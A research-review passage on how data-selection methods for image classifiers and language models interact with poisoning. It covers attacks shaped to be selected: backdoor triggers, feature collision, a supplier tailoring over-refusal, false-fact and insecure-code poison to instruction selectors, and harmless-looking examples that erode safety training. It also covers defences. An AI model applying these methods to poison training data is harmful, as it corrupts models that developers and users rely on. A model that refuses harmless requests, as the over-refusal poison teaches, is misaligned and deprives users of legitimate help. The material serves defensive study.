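The result also depends on which layer the features come from. For one attack on MNIST, the likelihood version had an AUC of 99.5% with the first layer and 38% with the last hidden layer. There, the adversarial images were less surprising than normal ones, which would give an E of about 0.4 under the same assumptions. Coverage selectors often use features from a late layer.

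Choosing adversarial examples can be useful if they have correct labels. Kim and colleagues trained existing models further on sets of 100 adversarial images drawn from different ranges of surprise. In one MNIST test, accuracy on adversarial images was 15.6% when the training images came from the lowest quarter of the range and 27.7% when they came from the whole range. Training on images from the whole range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons, which supports choosing a broad mixture rather than only the most surprising inputs. Every image in these sets was adversarial or artificially altered, so the experiment could not show whether selecting by surprise picks such images more often than ordinary ones.

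Simpler scores may find errors equally well. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, trained 32,200 models and confirmed that DeepGini, a simple score based on predicted probabilities, outperformed various surprise measures. Least confidence and entropy did about as well as DeepGini. But test sets made from adversarial examples that barely cross the decision boundary favour these scores, because such examples are designed to have small margins.

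Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* that confidence-based rankings may leave confident errors until late. Their alternative combines the final model's margin, the gap between its top two probabilities, with a measure of how much its predictions differ from those of earlier saved versions. Suppose the final model gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 for cat, dog and horse, but an earlier version gave 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The final margin is 0.97, but the distance between the two predictions is 0.78 out of a possible 1. A selector using this score might therefore find adversarial examples that fool only the final version of a model, but it would probably miss those that fool every version.

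### Poisons that target one test image

Some poisoning attacks use neither a trigger nor a wrong label. The attacker chooses one test image, called the target, and alters training images so that the trained model misclassifies the target. For example, an attacker might want the model to classify a certain photograph of an airplane as a frog.

In feature collision, the attacker slightly changes photographs of frogs until the model's internal features for them resemble those of the airplane. An annotator still sees frogs and labels them correctly. Training on these photographs teaches the model to associate the airplane's features with the label "frog".

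Gradient matching works on the training update instead. The attacker changes the frog photographs so that training on them moves the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the airplane with the label "frog" would:

gradient(target, wrong label) ≈ average of gradient(poison, its own label)

Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, argue without testing it that poisons usually lie near the boundary between classes, so uncertainty selection is more likely to pick them. For feature collision, whether this happens should depend on how closely the features match. A frog whose features only partly resemble the airplane's may well fall near the boundary. If the features matched perfectly, the model would make the same prediction for both images, so if it classified the airplane confidently, it would classify the frog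 just as confidently. Difficulty selection could still pick the frog, since the model would predict "airplane" and the label would be "frog".

A perfect match would also put all the poisons for one target in the same place, and farthest-first selection takes few examples from such a tight group.

### Effective poisons and gradient space

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) found that many poisons contribute nothing to an attack's success. The researchers examined attacks with 500 poisons, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and looked for the smallest subset that still made the attack work. With gradient matching against a network trained from scratch, only 8% of the poisons were effective. About 90% were effective in transfer learning, where the developer trains only the last layer of an existing network and the attacker has a much simpler gradient to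 match.

The effective poisons did not have the highest loss or the lowest confidence. Removing examples by either measure during training discarded many clean images without eliminating the effective poisons. This suggests that selecting for difficulty or uncertainty would not strongly favour these poisons once the model has begun training on them.

They did stand out in gradient space, where each example's position shows how training on it would change the model. During training, an effective poison's gradient moves away from the gradients of other examples in its class and towards the target's. Each poison starts from a different photograph and its gradient changes differently, so after a few epochs the effective poisons are also far from one another. Ineffective poisons stay in larger groups.

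Yang and colleagues' defence, EPIC, uses this isolation to detect poisons. It periodically finds medoids, which are examples chosen so that every other example in the class is close to one of them, and discards any medoid that represents only itself. Against gradient matching, EPIC reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 1%, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. Against Bullseye Polytope, a stronger attack related to feature collision, it reduced the rate from 86% to 1% in transfer learning with no loss of accuracy.

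A developer who used medoids to build a coreset would keep the examples that EPIC discards. If a 10% coreset of CIFAR-10 included all 40 effective poisons, their E would be 10, the maximum. If the other 460 poisons were selected at the average rate of 10%, the coreset would contain 86 poisons, and E for all 500 poisons would be 1.7. Counting all poisons equally could therefore hide a strong preference for the effective ones.

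As in sensitivity sampling, weights can offset this over-selection. If each selected example is weighted by the number of examples it represents, the 40 effective poisons keep the 0.08% influence they had in the full dataset. Without weights, their influence would rise to 0.8%, which is their share of the 5,000 selected images.

Farthest-first selection in gradient space should pick isolated poisons sooner than medoid selection. Suppose a poison is at distance 5 from the nearest medoid, so making it a medoid would reduce the total distance by 5. A new medoid in a crowded region that brought 1,000 examples closer by 0.01 each would reduce it by 10, so medoid selection would choose that one first. Farthest-first selection doesn't count those small improvements, so it would pick the poison first unless another example was even farther away.

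These are inferences from the isolation result, because Yang and colleagues measured how many effective poisons EPIC removed over repeated rounds. They did not measure how many a medoid or farthest-first selector would keep in a single coreset.

The inferences also apply only to selectors that use gradients calculated from the true labels, after some training on the poisoned data. In the first rounds of active learning, the model has seen neither the poisons nor their labels, and BADGE calculates gradients from the predicted label instead. A poison whose features perfectly matched the target's would then have the same gradient as the target, so it would be no more isolated than an ordinary airplane. An adaptive attacker might also make poisons that are less isolated. Yang and colleagues say that defeating EPIC would require effective poisons that form clusters, which they expect to be difficult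 to make. Farthest-first selection would also take fewer of these clustered poisons.

### Active learning with a malicious annotator

Lin and colleagues' study is sometimes relevant for the opposite reason, because its selective method did much better than random sampling when one annotator was malicious. The experiment used 3,000 training images from only two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and frogs. Ten of the eleven annotators made mistakes 5% of the time, and the eleventh deliberately labelled airplanes as frogs.

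The selector divided the pool into clusters and, within each, chose the images farthest from those already labelled. Without the malicious annotator, it needed an average of 572 labels to reach 89% accuracy, and random sampling needed 1,186. With the malicious annotator, it still reached 89% with about a third of the images, while random sampling stayed between 44% and 52%, about the level of guessing.

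However, the selective method had other protections that the baseline lacked. It added artificially altered images to the training set and checked each new model on a small, secure set of labelled images. If accuracy dropped, three more annotators examined the new labels. The method discarded images they disagreed on and reduced the trust placed in annotators whose labels they contradicted.

These protections, rather than the choice of images, probably account for most of the difference. The random-sampling baseline remained at about 50% even after it had used all 3,000 images. At that point every selector would have chosen the same set, so better selection alone could not have improved the result.

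The collapse is also surprisingly large. If the annotators shared the images equally, the malicious one would have mislabelled about 9% of the airplanes, or less than 5% of all the images. Ordinary mistakes would have raised the mislabelled share of all the images to about 9%, which would not normally reduce a two-class classifier to chance accuracy.

Lin and colleagues also tested feature collision, including poisons made for a model during active learning. Accuracy was similar for the two methods, although the selective one needed half as many labels. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of an attack on individual test images, and the researchers do not report how many poisoned or mislabelled images either method selected.

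## What happens when an attacker designs examples to be selected in active learning?

An attacker who knows how a selector ranks examples can design poison that ranks near the top, which can bring the enrichment factor close to its maximum. In one experiment by Zhi and colleagues, poison made up 0.5% of the pool but about 45% of the first batch of images sent for labelling. But the attack needed full access to the model and did no better than chance against other models.

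An attacker who designs examples to be selected controls their scores directly, as in the instruction-data attack that Ren and colleagues studied, whereas an ordinary trigger affects a score only by accident. Active learning makes this control easier because its scores don't use the label. But an honest annotator then labels the example, so the poison has to look normal to a person and still harm the model when its label is correct.

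### Early attacks

Researchers first studied this problem in computer security. Spam filters and intrusion detectors need a steady supply of new labels because attackers keep changing their methods, and those attackers also produce some of the data available for labeling. *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2012) proposed an "adding attack" and a "deleting attack". Both made selection less efficient for a simple statistical classifier. *Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014) argued that active learning relies on extra assumptions that attackers can exploit, and that it can worsen existing weaknesses.

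The 2014 paper also described an attack on uncertainty selection. In each round, the attacker adds a point close to the boundary between two classes, where the selector will choose it. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic. The attacker had to know the exact classifier after every round and the true distribution of the data, and the paper's demonstration used only two features. The attack also seemed to depend on annotators mislabelling the added points.

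Miller, Hu and colleagues therefore tested a version with accurate labels, although the attacker still knew the current boundary. In each round, the selector chose one example and the attacker added one point exactly on the boundary, at the place where labelling it would help the classifier least.

Uncertainty selection picked the added point every time. The pool contained that point and 190 ordinary examples, so random sampling would have picked it with probability 1/191. E was therefore 191, the highest possible value.

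With two features, the damage faded after about 15 rounds. In a second test, where the classifier distinguished images of the digits 5 and 6, the attack delayed learning for much longer. Uncertainty selection was the best strategy without the attack and the worst with it. Some of the added images looked like a 5 on top of a 6, similar to the hybrids in Lang and Baum's 1992 experiment. A second classifier labeled the images in this test, whereas a human annotator might have refused to label these hybrids.

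Mixing selection rules helped. The most successful mixture selected by uncertainty in a quarter of the rounds and in the rest chose the example expected to improve the classifier most. Under attack, its error fell quickly and steadily, and without an attack all the mixtures did about equally well. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review, points out that developers may want several selection rules anyway, for instance to find examples of unknown classes.

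### Making different images look the same to the model

Developers with little data often use transfer learning, training only a small classifier on top of a large public network. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, showed that an attacker who knows which public network the developer uses can control which examples are selected, even without knowing the classifier or the selection method.

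The attacker slightly alters images from all ten classes so that the network gives them nearly identical features. Annotators can still recognize the birds, horses and dogs, and label them correctly. The classifier therefore receives nearly the same input with ten different labels. Its best prediction is a probability of 0.1 for each class, which gives the maximum entropy. Labeling more of these images does not reduce the uncertainty, so entropy selection keeps choosing them.

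The researchers added 500 poisoned examples to each pool. The classifier started with 20 clean labels, and entropy selection then chose 500 more examples. In the table, E is the survival rate divided by the rate Müller and Böttinger give for random sampling.

| Dataset | Layers in classifier | Survival rate | Random sampling | E | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
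| STL-10 (photographs) | 1 | 100% | 12.6% | 7.9 | 86.2% | 34.7% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 2 | 86.0% | 12.6% | 6.8 | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 1.3% | 77 | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.2% | 1.3% | 64 | 42.8% | 34.1% |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 100% | 1.6% | 63 | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| Spoken commands | 2 | 99.8% | 1.6% | 62 | 26.3% | 14.1% |

A survival rate of 100% means that the entire labelling budget was spent on poisoned examples. This left the classifier with only its original 20 clean examples, which may by itself explain some of the lost accuracy. The classifiers for CIFAR-10 and spoken commands performed poorly even without an attack.

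The attacker did not need to know the selector, but the experiments used only entropy. Results should be very different for other selectors. Farthest-first selection takes about one example from a tight group, so its E would be about 0.02 in the STL-10 pool of roughly 4,500 images. BALD should also stop favoring the attacker's examples once all of its models have learned to give the ten labels equal probabilities on them.

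Training the public network along with the classifier completely cancelled the attack. But this takes more computation, and it requires many more labels than a developer has at the start. By the time the developer has enough, many of the labels may belong to poisoned examples.

### Getting past the selector and the annotator

*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) presents a backdoor attack in which a poisoned image must first be selected, and annotators must then give it the label the attacker wants. The annotators do not have to make a mistake, although the paper describes this step as misleading them, because the attacker adds a faint trigger to images that really do belong to the target class. For example, an attacker could add a trigger to harmless advertisements, which annotators would correctly label "acceptable". Once the model has learned to associate the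 trigger with that label, the attacker can add it to offensive advertisements to get them classified as acceptable.

An image with an ordinary trigger may not be selected, because the model could remain confident about it. The researchers instead trained a network to generate faint triggers that also left the model unsure.

The attacker could not see inside the model but could send it up to about 520,000 images. The model returned its probabilities in one version and only its predicted label in the other, where the attacker treated a wrong prediction as a sign of uncertainty.

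The selector considered images one at a time and sent any with a margin below 0.3 to annotators. Because the selector had no fixed budget, poisoned images did not displace clean ones as they did in Müller and Böttinger's experiment.

On ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack success rate could exceed 90% with poison making up less than 0.1% of the training images. When the attacker could see only predicted labels, the average success rate was 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. These rates are for triggers that were stronger at test time than in training. Adversarial training reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 to between 15% and 23%. The researchers warn that filtering out anomalies could conflict with the search for novel data.

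In June 2020, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the attack on their own model in Amazon SageMaker, a commercial platform that sends images to paid annotators. Its default rule selected images with a margin below 0.5. All the poisoned images passed, but this was almost guaranteed because they came from an attack designed for a stricter cut-off of 0.3. The test shows that the platform's default settings offered no extra protection, but not how much newly made poison would pass.

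The test of the annotators is more informative. The researchers submitted 1,000 images, 210 of them poisoned, and three people labelled each one without being warned that images might have been altered. The annotators gave poisoned images the label the attacker wanted 98.1% of the time and clean images the correct label 99.1% of the time. They answered "unsure" most often, 8.6% of the time, for photographs of crayfish with black-box triggers. They never gave a poisoned image the label of another class.

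### Making poison more uncertain

Zhi and colleagues measured selection more directly. Their attack, ALA, targets a model that a developer is updating with new data. The attacker ranks the new images by entropy and adds the trigger to the most uncertain ones from the target class. The attacker then searches for small changes, such as blur or a different brightness, that raise the entropy further.

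The tests used CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In each of ten rounds, the selector picked 1% of the original pool. The two clean-label triggers were SIG, a faint wave pattern, and CL, which starts from adversarial examples. The results are averages over attacks on each of the ten classes. The table shows the first round on CIFAR-10, with the SIG trigger and 0.5% poison.

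| Selector | Survival rate before optimisation | Survival rate after optimisation | E after optimisation | Poison in batch after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| Entropy | 23.8% | 89.4% | 89.4 | 44.7% |
| Least confidence | 23.8% | 95.8% | 95.8 | 47.9% |
| Margin | 4.6% | 32.4% | 32.4 | 16.2% |

The pool had 10,000 images, so 50 (0.5%) were poisoned and the first batch contained 100. After optimisation, entropy selection picked an average of 44.7 of the poisoned images, or 89.4% of them. Poisoned images therefore made up 44.7% of the batch, and dividing this by their 0.5% share of the pool gives an E of 89.4, out of a maximum of 100. Random sampling should pick 1% of the poisoned images on average, with only chance variation around that figure.

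Margin selection picked much less poison, probably because the attacker had optimised for entropy. Spreading the probability over many classes raises the entropy, but the margin depends only on the two most probable classes. Margin selection is not safe in general, though, since an E of 32 is still very high and the Double-Cross attack succeeded against a margin selector it targeted directly.

The backdoor also became more effective. With entropy selection, the final attack success rate was 29.7% before optimisation and 43.7% after it, compared with 16.4% for random sampling. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, so ordinary performance checks would not have revealed the attack.

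With 1% poison, the first batch was the same size as the set of poisoned images, so each survival rate in the next table is also the percentage of the batch that was poisoned. E is the same number without the percent sign. All columns except the first survival rate show results after optimisation.

| Dataset and trigger | Entropy, before optimisation | Entropy | Least confidence | Margin | Attack success, entropy | Attack success, random |
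|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SIG | 11.9% | 73.4% | 81.9% | 24.7% | 48.1% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, CL | 3.0% | 73.9% | 77.4% | 23.9% | 33.8% | 11.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, SIG | 7.8% | 79.4% | 76.0% | 9.8% | 34.2% | 21.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, CL | 0.0% | 61.2% | 64.5% | 8.4% | 22.4% | 13.3% |
| SVHN, SIG | 43.6% | 86.1% | 88.4% | 21.1% | 94.0% | 84.4% |
| SVHN, CL | 0.0% | 62.3% | 64.9% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

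When examples were selected by entropy or least confidence, more than 60% of the first batch was poisoned in every test. The highest attack success rate was 94%, on SVHN, but the same attack reached 84% with random sampling, so the 94% is weak evidence of selection's effect.

### Uncertain images before optimisation

The results before optimisation do not show how often entropy selection picks ordinary backdoored images, because the attacker had already put the trigger on the most uncertain images in the target class. We can estimate the effect of this choice. In a pool of 10,000, the 100 most uncertain images include an average of ten from the target class. An attacker who poisons 100 images from that class, starting with the most uncertain, will include those ten. If the trigger had no effect on entropy, about 10% of the poisoned images would be selected, or 20% if the attacker poisoned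 only 50.

The CIFAR-10 results for SIG, 11.9% with 1% poison and 23.8% with 0.5%, are only slightly above these levels. Most of the apparent preference therefore comes from the attacker's choice of images rather than the trigger. The SIG trigger seems to have made selection slightly less likely on Fashion-MNIST, but it made selection about four times as likely on SVHN.

The CL trigger made selection less likely on all three datasets. Entropy selection picked none of the unoptimised CL poison in the first round on Fashion-MNIST. This fits the earlier finding that an adversarial change can push an image so far past the boundary that the model becomes confident again.

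For SVHN with 0.5% poison, the paper reports identical survival rates for the SIG and CL triggers, including a first-round rate of 85.2% under entropy selection, which suggests a copying error. The 85.2% probably belongs to SIG, because it is about four times the expected 20%. With 1% poison, SIG's rate was also about four times the expected 10%, while CL's was zero.

### Later rounds

Nearly all the optimised poison that entered the CIFAR-10 training set did so in the first round. Over the next nine rounds, entropy selection picked almost none of the remaining poison, while random sampling would have picked about 9% of it. Zhi and colleagues suggest that training on the first batch moved the decision boundaries, which made the model's predictions on the remaining poison less uncertain.

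The model may also have learned the trigger and become confident about images that contained it. A comparison on SVHN with 1% poison supports this explanation. In the first round, entropy selection picked 44% of the SIG poison, which was not optimised, and 51% of the CL poison, which was optimised for ten steps. In later rounds, it picked less than 1% of the remaining SIG poison, whose backdoor worked, and about 13% of the remaining CL poison, whose backdoor did not. This matches the prediction that E falls once a model has learned the backdoor, but it is not conclusive because the two sets of images also differed in other ways.

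### Attacking an unfamiliar model

ALA needs the model's parameters from just before selection. When Zhi and colleagues tried their poisoned images on models with a different architecture or a different random starting point, the survival rate and attack success rate were about the same as with random sampling. Standard techniques for making attacks transfer between models did not help. Images with high entropy for one model often did not have it for another, even when the models performed similarly.

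The other attacks avoid this problem. Müller and Böttinger's attacker uses the same public network as the developer, and the Double-Cross attacker learns about the model by sending it many images. An attacker who could do neither would have much more trouble predicting which images the selector will pick.

ALA's pool was also unusual because the researchers had corrupted every image, for instance with noise or blur, until the model misclassified it. An ordinary pool contains many images that the model classifies correctly and confidently, so optimised poison would compete with fewer uncertain clean images. But the attacker might also have fewer uncertain images to start from. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

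Zhi and colleagues suggest choosing selection rules at random or combining several of them, much like the mixtures that Miller, Hu and colleagues tested. Either approach may help less when the selector picks many examples at once. Suppose a developer fills half of a 100-image batch by entropy and half at random. If ALA's 45 poisoned images have the highest entropy in the pool, the entropy half will still include all of them.

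Another option is to combine uncertain examples with confident ones, as *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) does to improve accuracy. The paper acknowledges that active learning may be vulnerable to poisoning. An equal split would limit highly uncertain poison to half of the batch, but it could let in poison that the model classifies confidently, which an uncertainty selector would skip.

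## For language-model data, are quality filters safer than novelty-seeking selection?

Quality filters are usually safer against ordinary bad data, such as careless or mismatched responses, but they aren't reliably safer against poison. Poisoned text can be fluent, detailed and relevant, and many quality filters favor those features. In one experiment by Ren and colleagues, a selector based largely on quality kept every insecure code example in the pool, while a difficulty selector kept none. With poison that taught a model to refuse harmless requests, the difficulty selector did much worse.

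### How selectors score instruction data

Instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, measures how little an instruction helps a model predict the response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, first train the model briefly on 1,000 varied examples. They then calculate its average loss on each response twice:

IFD = loss with the instruction / loss without the instruction

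Suppose the loss on a response is 2.0 without the instruction. The IFD is 0.3 if the instruction reduces the loss to 0.6, and 0.9 if it reduces the loss only to 1.8. The selector keeps the examples with the highest scores below 1. A score above 1 means that the instruction made the response harder to predict, so the response probably doesn't match the instruction.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) defines IFD as a ratio of perplexities instead, where perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The two versions can rank examples differently. If an instruction lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.4 for one response and from 0.5 to 0.4 for another, the loss ratio is 0.8 for both, but the perplexity ratios are 0.55 and 0.90. The perplexity version therefore favors responses that are already easy to predict, such as stock phrases.

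LESS, an influence method, estimates how much training on one example would reduce the loss on others. The developer supplies a few target examples of the skill that the model should gain. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, train the model on a random 5% of the pool, then score each candidate:

score = Σ over epochs of learning rate × cosine(candidate's update, target gradient)

The cosine is highest when training on the candidate would change the model in the same direction as training on the target examples. LESS uses the cosine because it ignores the size of the change. Short responses tend to have large gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection. LESS selects examples whose effect is similar to that of examples the developer already has, so it is not novelty-seeking.

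If the targets cover several tasks, LESS can favour tasks with generally high influence scores. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that LESS did slightly worse than random sampling on average with budgets of 10% and 15% (*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*). Their alternative, BIDS, first puts the scores for every target example on the same scale. It then repeatedly adds the candidate whose influence on some target most exceeds the average influence of the examples already selected. With a 10% budget, BIDS averaged 46.0 across seven benchmarks, compared with 44.4 for LESS and 44.9 for random sampling.

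AlpaGasus is a quality filter that asks ChatGPT to rate each example. DEITA, introduced in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), uses two smaller models trained to imitate ChatGPT's ratings. Their training data came from ChatGPT, which rewrote instructions to be more complex and responses to be more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed, then ranked the versions. DEITA goes through the pool from the highest score down and skips examples that add too little diversity, so it combines quality with elements of difficulty and coverage selection.

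InsTag tags each example by its meaning and the user's intentions. A selector can measure an example's complexity by its number of tags, or choose examples that add new tags to the selected set.

### Ordinary bad data

Liu and colleagues compared several scores on two pools, one of 300,000 mostly good examples and one of 100,000 poorer, more repetitive ones. They selected 6,000 examples each time, trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them, and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

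| Selector | Good pool | Poorer pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| DEITA's quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

IFD made little difference in the good pool but halved the model's score in the poorer one. The quality score helped in both, especially in the poorer pool, where there was more to filter out. The perplexity selector mostly picked examples with very short responses.

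However, not every quality score worked. Selecting examples by ChatGPT's direct rating of each response's accuracy, as AlpaGasus does, gave 4.44 in the poorer pool, less than random sampling. The researchers found that ChatGPT gave most examples similar scores unless it could compare several versions side by side.

### A supplier who shapes poison for the selector

Ren and colleagues studied a case in which a developer buys or collects data from outside suppliers, one of whom is dishonest. This supplier can add records to the pool but cannot change the clean data, the selector or the training process, and never learns which records the developer selected. The supplier can score records with a copy of the selector, which is realistic when the method is public.

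The researchers tested three payloads, meaning the harmful behaviours that the poison should teach:

- **Over-refusal:** the model refuses harmless requests.
- **False facts:** the model gives untrue answers.
- **Insecure code:** the model writes code with one of three weaknesses, such as letting an outsider run commands on the computer.

For each instruction, the attacker generates several responses that carry the payload and submits the one with the highest score. Poison made up 6% of the pool for insecure code and 9% to 10% for the other payloads. The selectors kept 15% of the pool, so E could not exceed 6.67.

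Ren and colleagues tested all six of the selectors described above. The table gives results for four of them.

| Payload | Selector | Main criterion | E | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | IFD | Difficulty | 6.07 | 91% |
| Over-refusal | LESS | Influence | 5.18 | 78% |
| Over-refusal | DEITA | Quality | 0.93 | 14% |
| False facts | IFD | Difficulty | 3.63 | 54% |
| False facts | DEITA | Quality | 3.59 | 54% |
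| False facts | AlpaGasus | Quality | 0.17 | 3% |
| False facts | LESS | Influence | 0.09 | 1% |
| Insecure code | DEITA | Quality | 6.67 | 100% |
| Insecure code | IFD | Difficulty | 0 | 0% |

A separate test of false facts with a smaller model gave almost the same results, with an E of 3.64 for DEITA and 0.20 for AlpaGasus.

Adapting the poison to the selector made a large difference. Without adaptation, the E for over-refusal was 1.21 with IFD, only slightly above random sampling. With LESS, E was 1.85 for an earlier, unadapted attack and 5.18 for the adapted one. A random selection of the same size had an E of 1.11 on the adapted poison, so the excess came from the selector.

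The poison also changed how the models behaved. One model refused none of the harmless test requests before training on the records that IFD selected, and 94% of them afterward. A model trained on DEITA's selection of code wrote insecure code in 56 of 90 tests in two training runs and in 41 of 90 in a third, compared with none for a model trained on clean data. General ability scores barely changed in either case, so a developer who checked only those would probably have missed the attack.

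### Which harms each score can detect

Whether a selector seeks quality or novelty does not predict these results. IFD and DEITA each strongly favoured two of the three payloads, and the two quality selectors gave opposite results on false facts. A better predictor is whether the harm lowers the score that the selector uses.

A refusal contains little detail or help, so DEITA's quality score should be low. But the same refusal could follow almost any request, so the instruction does little to make it more predictable, which raises its IFD. Insecure code may score well on DEITA because it can be complex, relevant and detailed, and DEITA was not trained to detect security weaknesses. An instruction to write a particular program makes much of the code easier to predict, which would lower its IFD. AlpaGasus may have rejected the false facts because it rates accuracy, whereas DEITA was trained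 to score helpfulness and detail. These explanations follow from the scoring rules, but Ren and colleagues did not test them separately.

The low values for AlpaGasus and LESS may also make them look safer than they are. All four selectors ranked the same pool of false facts, so an attacker who tailored the poison to AlpaGasus might do better. The evidence that IFD resists insecure code is stronger. CONCERT, a defence that requires a high rank from both DEITA and IFD, selected none of the insecure code even when the attacker chose from up to 32 responses per instruction to suit both selectors.

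### Why the highest scores matter more than the average

With a top-score rule, what matters is how much of the poison reaches the upper tail of the scores, not its average score.

Suppose the scores of clean examples follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a cut-off of 1.04 keeps the best 15%. One kind of poison has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Only about 0.4% of it passes the cut-off, even though it scores well above the clean data on average. Another kind has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and about 22% of it passes. If both kinds are rare, E is about 0.02 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

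This also explains why choosing the best of several responses works so well. In the over-refusal test with IFD, about 18% of the unadapted poison scored above the cut-off. If an attacker generates ten responses and each has an independent 18% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. Ren and colleagues used ten responses per instruction for this payload, and 91% of the adapted poison survived, so the attacker didn't need a way to write high-scoring refusals consistently.

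To measure the tail directly, Ren and colleagues calculated the share of the poison that scores above the cut-off for the best 15% of the clean data. Across the six combinations of payload and selector they examined, this share was at least 59.6% when the selector favoured the poison and at most 0.8% when it did not. A developer can calculate the share before training a model, but only with examples of the poison. A developer can therefore use it to check whether a selector is vulnerable to a known type of attack, but not to find unknown poison in a pool.

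Poison can be heavily over-selected even when a supplier provides little of the pool. With a 5% budget and the false-fact payload, E rose from 7.04 to 12.81 as the poison fell from 10% of the pool to 0.5%. This was partly because the 10% pool had twice as many poisoned records as the budget could hold, which limited E to 10, while the limit at 0.5% was 20. Despite the higher E, poison made up only about 6% of the training set at 0.5%, compared with 70% at 10%.

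### Larger scoring models

When Ren and colleagues calculated IFD with larger models, E for the false facts increased, although developers might expect a more capable model to be better at rejecting false statements.

| Size of scoring model | E for false facts, 5% budget |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 2.84 |
| 14 billion parameters | 5.12 |
| 32 billion parameters | 7.04 |

The researchers do not identify the cause, but the IFD formula suggests one. A larger model has usually learned more facts, so it may assign a higher loss to a false answer when given the question. Suppose a false answer has a loss of 2.0 without its question. If the question lowers the loss to 1.2 for a small model but only to 1.8 for a large one, the IFD is 0.6 for the small model and 0.9 for the large one. The larger model detects the error better, but the selector treats the higher IFD as a sign of useful difficulty.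 If this explanation is right, a model that had learned even more facts could give some false answers an IFD above 1, and the selector would discard them.

The attacker also doesn't need to use the same model as the developer. Poison shaped with an 8-billion-parameter model had an E of 7.07 in a test against a 32-billion-parameter model, but Zhi and colleagues' attack on image classifiers did no better than chance against unfamiliar models. Shaped text may transfer more easily because different language models respond similarly to the wording of a refusal or a false claim. *T-SHIRT* points out that selectors like IFD often choose examples for superficial features of their wording, which could make such an attack easier.

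### Harmless examples that weaken safety training

Some examples can do harm even though no attacker wrote them and nothing in them looks wrong. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, searched for these in Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of instruction data, after removing openly harmful content. They scored each example by its self-influence, which measures how much training on the example would reduce the loss on that same example:

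self-influence = gradient · gradient

This is the squared length of the gradient, so it ranks examples in the same order as a GraNd score calculated on the same model. More than 90% of the top examples had extremely short answers. Training on them weakened the model's safety, but it also made the model's answers too short to be much use to anyone. The researchers therefore added a term for length:

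adjusted score = log(self-influence + 1) + log(answer length + 1)

For example, a two-token answer with a self-influence of 1,000 has an adjusted score of 8.0, while a 200-token answer with a self-influence of 50 has one of 9.2. Selecting by the adjusted score would favor the longer answer, although its self-influence is much lower.

They compared this with an earlier method from He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. It is a simplified version of LESS that looks for harmless examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful ones. The developer needs ten harmful requests, each with both a harmful answer and a safe refusal:

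score = similarity to the harmful answers − similarity to the safe refusals

Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, on 100 examples chosen by each method. They then gave it 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The average rating was 1.18 before fine-tuning and 3.55 after training on 100 openly harmful examples.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
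|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 with the highest adjusted score | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| 100 chosen with He and colleagues' method | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |

Both methods therefore found harmless-looking examples that did about as much damage as openly harmful ones. The outliers also raised harmfulness significantly in a larger set of 2,000 Dolly examples, even when they made up just 1% of it, or about 20 examples.

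He and colleagues had earlier measured how often a model fully complied with 520 harmful requests. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, the model complied with 13%, compared with 67% after training on 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient. With Dolly, the rates were 8% and 53%. Many of the gradient-selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems.

One possible explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response. Guan and colleagues argue that training on very short answers changes these words and so disrupts the model's refusals. A dataset full of lists or calculations might have a similar effect, since those responses also begin in distinctive ways.

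The risk for curators depends on which kind of influence they measure. A selector that takes the examples with the largest gradients would choose Guan and colleagues' unadjusted outliers first. LESS removes the effect of gradient size, so it should not favour them for that reason. But if its target examples are mathematics problems or lists, it could well select the kind of data that He and colleagues found. Neither study tested this, because both deliberately chose examples to weaken safety.

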